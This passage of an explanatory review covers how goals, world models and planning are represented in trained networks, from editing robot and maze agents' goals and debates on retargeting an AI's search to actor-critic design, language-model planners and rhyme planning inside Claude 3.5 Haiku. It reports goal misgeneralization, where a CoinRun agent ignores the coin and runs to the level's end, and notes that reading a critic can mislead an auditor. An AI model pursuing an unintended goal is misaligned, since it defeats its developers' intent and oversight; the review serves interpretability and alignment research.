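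Even so, the goal affects this network in more than one place. A separate feature detects arrival and makes the taxi stop, and another determines how directly the taxi travels. An engineer who used the compass to steer the taxi to a new intersection would probably also have to trigger the arrival feature. Changing the destination in the input would be much simpler. The network can already be retargeted this way because it was trained on many destinations.

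In some networks that take a goal as input, when an edit is made matters as much as where it is made. OpenVLA, a robot control model with 7 billion weights, takes a camera image and a written instruction and produces the numbers for each movement one at a time. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) tried to switch it between simulated tasks it had already learned, such as putting a bowl in one place or another.

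| What the researchers edited | Trials in which the robot did the other task |
|---|---|
| The words of the instruction, at layer 8, with a fixed vector | 12 of 18 |
| Layers 12 to 20, with fixed vectors or a single replacement before the first movement number | 0 of 158 |
| Layer 24, replacing activity for every movement number | 15 of 18 |

Up to about layer 12, the goal depends mainly on the words of the instruction, and from layer 16 it depends mainly on the last position before the output. Editing that last position can change the first number of a movement, but the network computes the later numbers from the instruction, which still contains the old goal. The instruction acts as an extra copy of the goal, much like the unedited channels in the maze network.

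The same may be true of the language model tested on text mazes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replaced the model's activity with activity from a maze where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Replacing the activity in a single layer never changed the next move in 456 attempts, whereas replacing it in all the layers always did. Probes had found the goal's approximate location in some of the same layers, so a goal that can be read from a layer can't necessarily be changed there.

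The effect of an edit can depend on the model's design. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied five other robot models. In four, editing the part that processes images and language could restore the choice of task when the robot had no instruction. The edit did not work in the fifth, which has no separate part of this kind.

The researchers also recorded activity from the part of one model that generates movements, and replayed it in a real robot arm after moving the target object by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position. Without the replayed activity, it went to the new one. The replay therefore restored a movement to a fixed place rather than a goal that the robot could pursue in a changed scene.

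A changed action is also weak evidence of a changed goal. *ManipScope* (2026) replaced a robot model's internal representation of the near future with one from a different task. The joint commands shifted by about a third as much as they did when the whole instruction changed. However, they shifted towards the other task's target by an average of only 0.56 millimetres, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* has a related limit, since its edits changed the Sokoban agent's route but not its goal.

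### Whether a search could serve a new goal

A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that the fastest search for one goal is usually bad at any other. The chess engine Stockfish searches quickly because its heuristics estimate which moves are likely to win. If someone wanted it to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has, the search procedure could still try moves, but its evaluation of positions and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Stockfish would probably need a separate round of learning to get good heuristics for pawns.

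Wentworth answers that a general planner can produce its own heuristics, like the straight-line distance in a maze. Such heuristics exist, but the evidence from trained networks so far favours the objection. In Hamrick and colleagues' tests, MuZero's learned policy and values did not carry over well even to new mazes with the same goal.

Another reader thought the loss of efficiency might be acceptable, because only AI systems that generalise widely are likely to be dangerous, and such a system could pursue a new goal reasonably well, if not as well as its old one. The first reader replied that the gap could be as large as the one between modern neural networks and an older generation of machine learning, so retargeted systems might lose out to unmodified ones. They disagree partly about how much competition there will be.

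Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised a different problem. An AI with limited computing power might consider ten plans, or a million, and choose the best. Most of its intelligence would then go into coming up with the plans. If all the plans are ways to win at chess, changing the AI's goal to saving pawns would only make it choose the winning plan that saves the most pawns. MuZero's search has this weakness because it relies on a learned policy to propose moves.

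Wentworth responded that a general search creates plans by generating smaller problems, each with its own goal, rather than receiving a finished list of plans. Replacing all of these goals would stop the AI from planning, so Wentworth would replace only the outermost one, which the others serve. Shah accepted that a trained AI could work like this and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail if it did. He still expected real systems to rely more on skills fitted to their training, with search in a minor role.

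They also disagreed about whether someone with complete access to a human brain could easily retarget its search. Shah expected that they could not. Wentworth thought it was possible, because people take on arbitrary tasks at work all the time. But he expected the result to be very unlike a normal person, because most people act from habit much of the time, while someone with a fixed outermost goal would pursue it single-mindedly.

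### Imperfect tools and built-in planners

Retargeting requires highly capable interpretability tools. Shah compared it with debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. If a debater could show only that its opponent was thinking about making a pathogen, that would help the judge, but it would not be enough to replace the opponent's goal. The experiments support this, since reading a goal was often easy in cases where changing it failed.

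One reply is that partial knowledge could still be useful in training. If developers could detect a search process and read its target, they could stop, change the training and start again. If the search appeared early enough, they would not have to complete an expensive training run each time. They would need tools for recognising a bad goal, but not for writing a good one into the finished system.

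Another reader pointed out that Wentworth's method also suits systems whose programmers deliberately build a planner that uses a world model. An engineer would look for concepts in the world model and set the value of each by hand. An advantage of designing agents with separate goals is that nobody would have to hope that training had produced a search process, or look for it. But early in training, the AI may not yet have the concepts that its developers want it to value. Later it may learn things, or consider unusual plans, that stretch a concept beyond the cases it was meant for. Developers would also have to decide which concepts to value and exactly how much.

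### Interpreting the world model alone

Thane Ruthenis argues in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) that researchers would not need to find the AI's search process. They would need to understand only what the AI knows, not its plans, habits or existing goals. Once they had found the right concept, they could train the AI further to pursue it, keep only the world model and train a new policy on it, or write a search procedure by hand and run it on the world model.

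Ruthenis expects world models to be the easiest part of an AI to interpret. Many other parts, including the planner and any learned habits, have to read the world model, so its contents should follow a consistent format. Researchers who worked out that format could use it to decode the whole world model. But a habit's inner workings could be arbitrary, because other parts use only its output.

The plan also requires the knowledge to be in one place. Ruthenis gives the example of an AI that plays chess against a person while arguing with them. A heated argument may distract the opponent from the game, and the opponent's moves may reveal how they think, so the AI benefits from connecting what it knows about both. Current language models do not always make such connections. After researchers edited one so that it located the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it answered questions about the tower as if it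 were there, but did not mention the tower when asked about Rome. Ruthenis suspects that unified world models appear only in more capable systems, or that researchers have not yet learned to see them.

The Manhattan network gives some support to both sides. Beckmann and colleagues used one method to find directions in its activity for thousands of intersections, and identified 99.6% of them with at least 90% accuracy. This is the kind of consistent format that Ruthenis predicts. But the network still made illegal turns on 8.5% of test trips much longer than its training trips. The map was accurate, but the signal for the taxi's current position became weak and other intersections interfered with it. The researchers therefore advise against looking for a single, self-contained world model, and prefer to study the various processes by which a network represents its surroundings and uses those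 representations.

Training a new policy on an existing world model is the most practical of Ruthenis's options, because Dreamer 4 already trains its policy inside a frozen world model. But the world model must have learned to predict more than the old goal needed, and MuZero's training did not require this.

Readers of the post mainly doubted that the AI's world model would contain the right concepts. One was optimistic about finding the concept of a chair, but not human values, or even "humans" if the concept had to cover unusual cases such as a person's mind running on a computer. Another argued that an AI may have several concepts that roughly match a human one, or none, depending on its training, so researchers would have to influence how the AI learns its concepts as well as read them afterwards. Ruthenis agreed that "human values" might be too muddled to find, but expected simpler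 targets, such as doing what a person means by an instruction, to be more definite. If even those were missing, the natural abstraction hypothesis would be false, and Wentworth's plan would fail for the same reason.

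## One network for choosing actions and predicting reward

Ruthenis's plan depends on an AI keeping its knowledge separate from its habits and goals. But in many networks trained by reinforcement learning, the same layers help both to choose actions and to predict reward. Researchers have trained such agents both with shared layers and with separate ones, so they can compare the results directly.

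### Two outputs and one loss

An actor-critic agent has two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic estimates the state's value, V(s). Training adjusts the probability of the chosen action according to its advantage, which is the reward the agent went on to collect minus the critic's estimate. If the critic predicted 8 and the agent collected 9, the advantage is +1 and the action becomes more likely. If the agent collected 7, the action becomes less likely. Without a critic, even a poor action would become more likely if some reward followed it.

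The actor and critic often share most of their layers, called the trunk, and differ only in a small final part, called a head. In a simple form, the combined loss for one action is

loss = −A · log π(a | s) + c · (V(s) − R)² − b · H

A is the advantage, which training treats as a fixed number, and R is the reward collected from that point on. H measures how evenly the actor spreads its probability over the actions, so the last term encourages exploration. The constants c and b set the relative weights of the terms. Most of the experiments below use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), whose first term also limits how far one update can change the action probabilities.

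Each head learns from its own part of the loss, but a weight w in the trunk affects both outputs. Leaving out the exploration term, and with α as the learning rate, each update changes w by

−α · (slope of the action term + c · slope of the value term)

Suppose the action term has a slope of −0.2, so raising w would improve the choice of action. The value term has a slope of +0.6, and c is 0.5. The total slope is −0.2 + 0.3 = +0.1, so training lowers w and makes the choice slightly worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how either term can dominate. If c is too large, the trunk can learn features that suit the critic but not the actor, while if c is too small, the critic can be inaccurate, which destabilises training.

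### Two levels that look alike

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, identified a conflict that no choice of c removes. Imagine two levels of a video game whose opening screens differ only in their backgrounds. In both, the agent should move right. The goal is 10 steps away in the first level and 20 in the second, and reaching it earns 10. With a discount of 0.99, the opening screens have these values:

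10 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.0

10 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 8.2

An actor can treat the two screens as the same, but a critic that does so can at best predict 8.6 for both, which is wrong by about 0.4 each time. To reduce this error, the network has to tell the levels apart, and the background is the only clue. Training therefore rewards it for learning that, say, black backgrounds mean a short level. In a new level, the background doesn't indicate length, but an actor that shares the trunk with the critic may have come to depend on it.

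The paper's example uses two levels of a game called Ninja, which a trained agent completed in 24 and 50 steps. With a discount of 0.999, the true values differ only slightly, at about 9.8 and 9.5, yet the agent still gave the shorter level a higher value. Its estimates also rose almost steadily as it moved through a level, as they would if they were based on the number of steps remaining. An agent trained on 10,000 levels instead of 200 did not show this pattern. It predicted value less accurately but played new levels better.

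*Understanding RL Vision* reports similar signs of memorisation in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to a coin. A network trained on 100 levels completed over 99.9% of them but only about 63% of new ones. Its value estimate rose smoothly towards the end of a level and depended on irrelevant background objects.

### Training the two roles at different times

*Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) tested the obvious remedy, using two networks, with PPO on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with procedurally generated levels. The agents learned much less well than those with a shared network. Raileanu and Fergus attribute this to the action term giving sparse and noisy information about which features of an image matter, while the value term gives more.

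Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) therefore keeps two networks but periodically passes features from one role to the other. In the policy phase, the agent plays 32 rounds, and after each round the two networks train separately on the new data. In the auxiliary phase, the policy network makes six passes through the data from all 32 rounds and learns to predict value through an extra head. Its loss is

½ (V(s) − R)² + KL(old policy, new policy)

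The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the action probabilities move away from what they were before the phase. The network's choices thus stay nearly the same while it learns features that help to predict value, and the extra head is there only to help it learn them.

Over 100 million steps, PPG learned faster than a carefully tuned PPO agent in nearly every game. One pass through each batch of data was almost always enough to train the policy, while extra training of the value function kept helping up to about six auxiliary passes. PPO does best with three passes for both, probably because its value function needs the extra training.

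A version of PPG with a single network did almost as well. It blocked the value term from changing the trunk during the policy phase. The most important factor is therefore when prediction errors can change the shared weights, and a second network is only one way to control this. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) reports a similar result for another kind of algorithm, in which sharing a transformer worsened performance unless the transformer stayed frozen while the critic trained. *ADAPT* (2026), an industrial navigation system, blocks the value term from its shared layers throughout training.

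### Predicting advantage instead of value

PPG still trains the policy network to predict value, so Raileanu and Fergus looked for a training signal that depends less on the level. Their decoupled advantage actor-critic (DAAC) trains a separate critic, and the policy network predicts the advantage of each action. In the example above, an agent that normally moves right would lose one step by standing still, which reduces the value by 1%, or 0.09 in the first level and 0.08 in the second. The advantages therefore differ by less than 0.01, while the values differ by almost 0.9, so telling the levels apart barely improves the network's predictions.

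A second version, IDAAC, adds a small network that is trained to predict which of two observations from the same level came first. Training adjusts the policy network's features to make this prediction harder, so that they contain less information about how many steps remain.

The agents trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game for 25 million steps and then played new levels. The table gives average scores over ten runs, scaled separately for training levels and new levels so that PPO scores 100 on each.

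| Agent | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, shared network | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did better on the training levels and the decoupled agents did better on new ones, as the theory predicts. The difference is clearest in the game Climber, where PPG scored 10.2 in training and 2.8 on new levels, while DAAC scored 10.0 and 7.8. But the averages depend heavily on two games, BigFish and Plunder, in which DAAC scored four to five times as much as PPO. DAAC scored about 30% more than PPO in the median game, and less in CaveFlyer.

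Raileanu and Fergus also tested each change alone. DAAC did better on new levels than an agent with separate networks whose policy network predicted value instead of advantage, and better than a shared network that predicted both value and advantage. So separating the networks and choosing what to predict both matter, although their paper gives no firm theoretical reason why advantage works so well. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) uses DAAC because its agent also has to handle new tasks.

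### What actor and critic come to represent

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) measured what the separate networks learned, which performance alone does not show. It used mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The table shows how the information in each separate PPO network differed from that in a shared one.

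| What the network's activity gives information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether one observation directly followed another | −96% | +324% |

An example from the paper explains most of this pattern. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line, accepting good ones and rejecting defective ones. An ideal actor needs only two internal states, one for each action. An ideal critic needs the number of parts remaining, because the remaining parts determine the future reward. This number differs between levels and changes predictably from step to step. The critic does not need information about whether the current part is defective. An actor with only the critic's information would have to reject every part, because accepting a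 defective one ends the episode.

Garcin and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse an agent can do on new levels than on its n training levels:

gap ≤ D · √(2I / n)

D is the width of the range of possible values, and I is the information in the actor's activity about which level it is in. With 200 levels, I can be at most ln 200, or about 5.3, which gives a limit of 0.23 D. Reducing I by 20% lowers the limit by only about 11%, so this result alone cannot explain gains as large as those on Procgen.

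The rise in the actor's information about future reward is surprising, because the separate actor was not trained to predict reward. Garcin and colleagues traced the rise to the agent's experience. Although the critic shares no weights with the actor, it affects which actions training reinforces, and the agent then visits situations in which the screen reveals more about future reward. The actor extracted about the same share of the available information as before.

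The same study helps explain why PPG succeeds even though it trains the actor to predict value. PPG does this with large batches of varied data, so the actor tends to learn facts about value that hold in every level. When the researchers varied the batch size, performance improved only with large, diverse batches.

The evidence conflicts on whether PPO does better with separate networks. Garcin and colleagues found that simply giving PPO two networks improved its scores, and that the separate networks beat a shared one with four times as many weights. Cobbe and colleagues had found the reverse. Both groups used Procgen, so the difference probably comes from details of training.

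### A shared network that played better

The best-known evidence for sharing comes from Go. DeepMind (2017) announced that AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero, used one network where earlier versions had used one to select moves and another to predict the winner. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give its loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c · (sum of squared weights)

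Here z is the result of the game (+1 or −1), and v is the network's prediction of z. The search visited moves in proportions π, and p is the network's estimate of π.

To test the design, Silver and colleagues trained shared and separate networks on the same fixed set of games, then gave each the same search method and five seconds per move. The shared network predicted professional players' moves slightly less accurately but predicted game results more accurately. It also played about 600 Elo points stronger, an expected score of about 97% against the program with separate networks. One reason is speed, since using a single network leaves time for more search. The researchers consider a second reason more important: learning both tasks pushes the network towards features with several uses. They do not report how much each reason contributed.

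Several differences could explain why sharing worked better in Go than in Procgen. A Go program receives the whole position as input, so it does not have to infer the length of a hidden level from the scenery. The stones that determine who is winning also tend to determine which move is good. AlphaGo Zero's actor learns from search results, which are a much clearer signal than the reward after a single action. AlphaGo Zero also uses its value estimate during play, so a better critic directly improves its moves, whereas a PPO agent's critic affects only training. MuZero's prediction function keeps this shared design.

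Sharing a network should therefore help most when choosing actions and predicting reward require the same features, and the training signal for one of them is too weak for the network to learn those features from it alone. Agents with simpler inputs often learn well with separate networks, so Cobbe and colleagues suspect that sharing is more valuable when the inputs are images. Sharing is more likely to hurt when predicting reward accurately requires facts about particular training levels that aren't needed to choose good actions.

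### Telling only the critic which level it is in

If a critic needs the level's identity as input but an actor does better without it, a designer can give it to the critic alone. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* by giving the critic an arbitrary number for each training level.

The paper explains the benefit with a small example. In an easy level, the right action earns 1 and the wrong one 0.9. In a hard level, the right action earns 0.2 and the wrong one 0. As the agent improves, a critic that cannot distinguish the levels comes to predict about 0.6 for both. The wrong action in the easy level then has an advantage of +0.3, so training reinforces it, while the right action in the hard level has an advantage of −0.4, so training discourages it. These errors cancel on average, and in the paper's simplified model the agent still finds the best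 policy eventually, but many updates make its policy worse before then.

On new levels of the Procgen games, a critic with a separate output for each training level raised the average score by 40.8%. A simpler method, which rescales the critic's features for each level, raised it by 21.2%. In BipedalWalker, a simulated walking task, giving the level number to the actor as well as the critic made performance collapse on both old and new terrain. Training a completely separate critic for each terrain slowed learning, so critics benefit from sharing features even when their predictions differ.

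### What separation does for reading and control

A separate critic has a clear role and a narrow interface, since the actor's training uses only one number from it per state. But a PPO agent does not use its critic after training, so editing the critic's values then would not redirect the agent. To give the agent a new goal, an engineer would have to train the critic on a new reward and then use it to retrain the actor. In AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, the search uses the value output when choosing every move, so changing that output can change the move without any retraining.

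As with the Sokoban network, reading the critic can mislead an auditor about what the actor pursues. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun levels in which the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the end of the level, so neither had learned the intended goal of getting the coin.

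An actor with its own network still contains information about value, as Garcin and colleagues' measurements show. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) found the same in language models that learn to solve problems by reinforcement learning. A linear probe on the model's activity predicted the model's average success on a problem about as well as a separate critic of the same size, and often better. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because its input included activity from one attempt at the problem and the critic's did not. As with any probe, the model may not use the information the probe detects.

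A shared network can still be edited precisely. In *Understanding RL Vision*, researchers studied a shared CoinRun network trained on many different levels. They found a feature for buzzsaws, an obstacle in the game, and edited the weights to make the agent blind to them. The agent then failed 12.76% of levels because of buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, while other failures didn't change measurably. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, the figure was 32.20%, so the edited network could still detect some of them by other means.

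Varied training made such features easier to find. Two researchers could interpret 4% to 53% of the features they examined in networks trained on 100 levels, and 70% to 96% in networks trained on 100,000 levels. The ratings were subjective, but the networks with more interpretable features also tended to play new levels better. An engineer who wants to understand an actor may therefore gain more from varied training than from giving it a separate critic. A network with separate outputs for actions and value may also still use the same internal features for both. The Sokoban network had its own value head, but its path channels served as both plan and value estimate.

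## Language models that predict, plan and judge with the same weights

The actor and critic of a PPO agent often share a trunk, but each has its own output. A large language model has only one kind of output, a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), but it can fill every role in a decision. Given a description of some toy blocks, it can restate where each block is, predict what a move would do, suggest a move, or judge whether a move helps. The model uses the same weights for every role, and the prompt (the text it receives) determines which one it fills.

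### One decision in Blocksworld

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a planner based on this principle, called Reasoning via Planning (RAP). RAP uses one prompt to get actions from a language model and another to get predictions, and it uses a tree search similar to MuZero's to choose which futures to explore. Most of the experiments used LLaMA-33B, which is far less capable than today's models.

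One of their tests was Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. Suppose a red, a blue and an orange block are on the table, and the goal is to have red on blue and orange on red. RAP would work as follows:

1. Ordinary software lists the moves the rules allow, which at first are to pick up any of the three blocks.
2. The language model, prompted with a few solved puzzles, gives each move a probability. The logarithm of this probability is one part of the move's reward.
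3. With a different prompt, the same model predicts which facts about the blocks the move would change. The software updates the description accordingly.
4. The software compares the predicted description with the goal. Each condition met adds to the reward, and meeting all of them adds a very large amount.
5. The search continues from the predicted position until it meets the goal or reaches a depth limit, and then updates the Q values of the moves along the path.

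The model may well start by putting orange on red. This meets one condition, but red can't move onto blue with orange on top of it, so a four-move limit leaves too few moves to meet both. On a later pass, the search tries picking up red first, finds a path that meets both conditions, and returns it. In a similar puzzle in the paper, when LLaMA wrote out a plan without searching, it put orange on red too early and couldn't go back.

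| Method | 2-move puzzles | 4-move puzzles | 6-move puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, writing out a plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4, writing out a plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 passes | 100% | 88% | 42% |

More attempts alone do not explain the improvement. When LLaMA wrote ten plans for each puzzle and any correct one counted, it still solved only 23%, 7% and 0%. But the software contributed a good deal by ruling out illegal moves and checking positions against the goal. The search also let the model treat each predicted position as a new, shorter puzzle, without the moves that led to it.

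### Mistakes that the predictor and the judge share

RAP leaves more of the judging to the language model when it solves school maths problems. An action is now a smaller question, such as how many apples are left, and the prediction is the model's answer to it. The reward is

reward = helpfulness^α × confidence^(1 − α)

Helpfulness is the model's estimate of whether the question is useful, taken from the probability it gives to "Yes". Confidence is the share of several sampled answers that agree with the most common one. α sets the balance between the two. Neither involves checking the answer against anything outside the model, so if the model misreads the problem in the same way every time, the confidence is still 1.

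With ten passes, RAP solved 48.6% of the problems. LLaMA solved 29.4% with one ordinary attempt, and 46.8% when the researchers took the most common answer from ten. The search did little better than this vote, though combining the answers from all ten passes raised RAP's score to 51.6%. RAP helped more with logic puzzles, where the model also judged its own steps. It produced a fully correct proof 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.8% for ordinary written reasoning. Each step in these proofs applies one stated rule, which may be easier to check than a step in a word problem.

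If a predictor and a judge share weaknesses, more false predictions can get past the judge. As a rough illustration, suppose a predictor is wrong 20% of the time. If a judge with unrelated weaknesses misses 20% of those errors, it accepts false predictions in 4% of all cases. If a judge with the same weights as the predictor misses 80% of them, it does so in 16% of cases. Hao and colleagues measured how often RAP solved the problems, but not how often its judge accepted a false prediction, so the size of this effect is unknown. A researcher could measure it by giving the same wrong predictions to judges built from the same model and from unrelated ones.

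A separate judge would not solve the whole problem. The Blocksworld software shares no weights with the language model, but it judges the position the model predicts rather than the real one. If the model wrongly predicts that red has moved onto blue, the software counts that condition as met.

In Blocksworld, the model's role in proposing moves also affects how it judges them, because a move's reward includes the probability that the model gives it. A move with a low probability therefore starts with a lower score, even if it leads to a good outcome. Hao and colleagues found this part of the reward essential for Blocksworld but not very helpful for maths.

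### Modules made of prompts

In RAP, a search procedure written by people coordinates the roles. The neuroscientist Ida Momennejad, whose experiment on changed rewards and paths tested the successor representation, helped design a planner that divides the work further. *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, bases its design on five processes that neuroscientists associate with particular brain regions. In the block puzzle, they would work roughly like this:

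| Process | What it would do with the blocks |
|---|---|
| Task decomposition | Make "red on blue" the first subgoal |
| State prediction | Work out where the blocks would be after a move |
| State evaluation | Estimate how far that position is from the goal |
| Conflict monitoring | Catch a move that breaks a rule |
| Task coordination | Decide when a subgoal is complete and what comes next |

According to the paper, language models can often carry out these processes one at a time, but have trouble coordinating them to reach a goal without help. In a talk about the work, Easterbrook and Momennejad summarise the result as better planning and multi-step reasoning, with substantially less hallucination (invented claims).

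The preprint *A Prefrontal Cortex-inspired Architecture for Planning in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and colleagues, 2023) describes the prefrontal cortex as having "specialized modules", but the journal version refers to component processes "predominantly associated with" certain regions. This more cautious wording fits the evidence from brain damage in animals. The artificial architecture is easier to divide into modules than the brain is, because its designers know where each module begins and ends.

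Such parts can pass or fail the four tests for a module, depending on what an engineer changes. Suppose a predictor and a judge are the same language model with different prompts. Each has a clear role, and they exchange only a short text. Rewriting the judge's prompt doesn't change the predictions, and another model or an ordinary program can replace the judge. By these tests they are modules, and better ones than MuZero's learned functions, which work only with one another's hidden states.

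The roles fail the second test at the level of weights. If an engineer trains the model further to make it a stricter judge, the predictor changes too. A weakness in the model, such as confusion about which block "it" refers to, can affect both roles however carefully the engineer writes the prompts. Separate prompts are therefore enough to let someone inspect or replace a part, but they give little protection against errors that come from the shared weights.

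### Predicting and acting in one stream of text

A language model can also fill several roles within a single answer. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps by training models from scratch on artificial crafting tasks. Each model had to make a target item by combining materials over several turns, and some of the materials in its stock were useless. The prompt did not list the recipes, so the model had to learn them in training.

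One version of the model wrote only its next action. The other first worked backwards from the target through the recipes, wrote down what each would produce, and then acted. The researchers call this an internalised world model. Planning this way raised the average success rate from 89.5% to 98.9% on tasks that needed at most five steps, by 39.3 percentage points on tasks of six to eight steps, and by 45.8 points on longer ones. The version that wrote only actions learned faster at first and used less text, but its performance levelled off sooner.

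Predicting consequences is the most likely reason for the gain, but the longer answers also gave the network more computation for each action. They also stated the recipes during training, whereas the other version had to infer them from examples of actions.

Models trained only on short tasks had learned the recipes but failed at long plans. They solved 93% of new short tasks in at least one of eight attempts, but under 1% of medium-length tasks and none of the longest. When the researchers added 5% of the available medium-length examples to the training data, success on medium-length tasks rose to 52%. The network could therefore have a good transition model for single steps and still be unable to chain the steps together, even though it used the same weights for both.

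Men and colleagues also tried to teach a trained model new recipes by having it imitate a teacher model that knew them. This sometimes damaged the student's knowledge of existing recipes without fully teaching it the new ones. The recipes are spread through weights that the model also uses for everything else, so changing one piece of knowledge can disturb the rest.

### Separate adapters on a shared network

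A single network can have some separate weights for each role. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* with DWELL, an agent built on a model that processes images and text and has 3 billion weights. They froze the model and attached two adapters, which are small sets of extra trainable weights. The network works as a world model when one adapter is active and as a policy when the other is.

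The world model keeps a running internal state z, an array of numbers, and computes it in two ways:

zₜ = Σ(zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

ẑₜ = Ψ(zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Σ computes the new state using the latest observation oₜ, while Ψ predicts it from the previous state and action alone. Training makes Ψ's prediction ẑ match Σ's state z. The agent can then practise without the real environment and without rendering the imagined scene. The policy picks an action, Ψ predicts the next state, a small reward model scores it, and the cycle repeats. In the real environment, the agent follows its policy without comparing possible futures, so it resembles Dreamer more than MuZero.

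The table shows success rates for agents based on the same model. PPO and GRPO are model-free methods, and LeWorldModel is another world model that predicts internal states.

| Agent | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Navigation | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13% | 14% | 23% | 1% |
| PPO | 29% | 22% | 28% | 6% |
| GRPO | 21% | 19% | 73% | 10% |
| LeWorldModel | 44% | 29% | 29% | 13% |
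| DWELL | 53% | 51% | 39% | 18% |

DWELL did best where an action's later effects matter most, as in Sokoban and in FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes. GRPO did far better at navigation, probably because the current view usually shows which way to go.

In DWELL, the same adapter produces both the predicted state and the state it should match, so the two could agree perfectly while containing nothing useful, for example by never changing. To prevent this, DWELL ties z to the output of a separate, frozen image network. Removing this reference lowered performance in both environments tested, Sokoban and navigation. Removing the training signal that makes predictions match later states lowered it further.

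The adapters do better on the second test than roles that differ only in their prompts, because training the policy's adapter leaves the world model's weights untouched. But their interface is much wider than a short text, because the policy reads the whole internal state. The world model also can't stay fixed while the policy improves. When the researchers froze it after its initial training, the agent kept pace at first and then stopped improving, probably because its new behaviour led to situations the world model had never learned about. World models that generate web pages are used similarly to train browser agents, and the DWELL paper notes that their designers commonly freeze them while the policy learns.

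### A rhyme chosen before the line

Designers assigned the roles in all these systems. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, to see whether an ordinary language model plans without assigned roles.

The researchers first build a stand-in for the model, in which 30 million features replace the original neurons. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". For a given prompt, the researchers trace how the features influence one another and the output. They then test the resulting hypothesis by changing the same features in the original model.

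One prompt was the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model's second line ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A model that produces one token at a time could instead improvise most of the line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

The "rabbit" features also helped the model choose the word "like" partway through the line, which set up a comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different transition that led to "habit". In another test, they suppressed the features for both words and activated a feature for "green", trying this at each token in turn. The edit changed the final word only when they made it at the line break. This is good evidence of a plan, because if the feature had made "green" more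 likely wherever it was active, the edit should have worked at later tokens too.

Lindsey and colleagues then activated the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. The model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time and usually wrote a sensible sentence leading to it. Although it lasts only briefly, the planned word works much like the replaceable goal that researchers looked for in the maze network, because its location is known and the rest of the model adapts to a new word put there.

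The edit also stopped the new lines from rhyming in the published examples. After a first line ending in "light", the edited model wrote about a meadow's "verdant green". After a line about a robot named Claude, it wrote one ending in "helpful and green", which also doesn't make much sense. The model normally uses the rhyme to choose its target word, but the edit skips that step, and nothing later in the model corrected the word once it was in place.

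Claude had at least two candidate words ready and wrote towards one of them. The experiments don't show that it compared the lines the two words would lead to, which planning in the narrower sense requires. The evidence that Claude chose a goal in advance is therefore stronger than the evidence that it searched.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because the stand-in lacks the right features. They estimate that their tracing gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases come from that quarter. The stand-in copies the original model's attention patterns, so it cannot show why the model moved information from one token to another.

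### Features with many uses

Lindsey and colleagues found that the model uses the same parts in very different tasks. One feature becomes active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. It helps with 36 + 59 and is also active in tables of costs, astronomical records and academic references. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, the model can calculate the year by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

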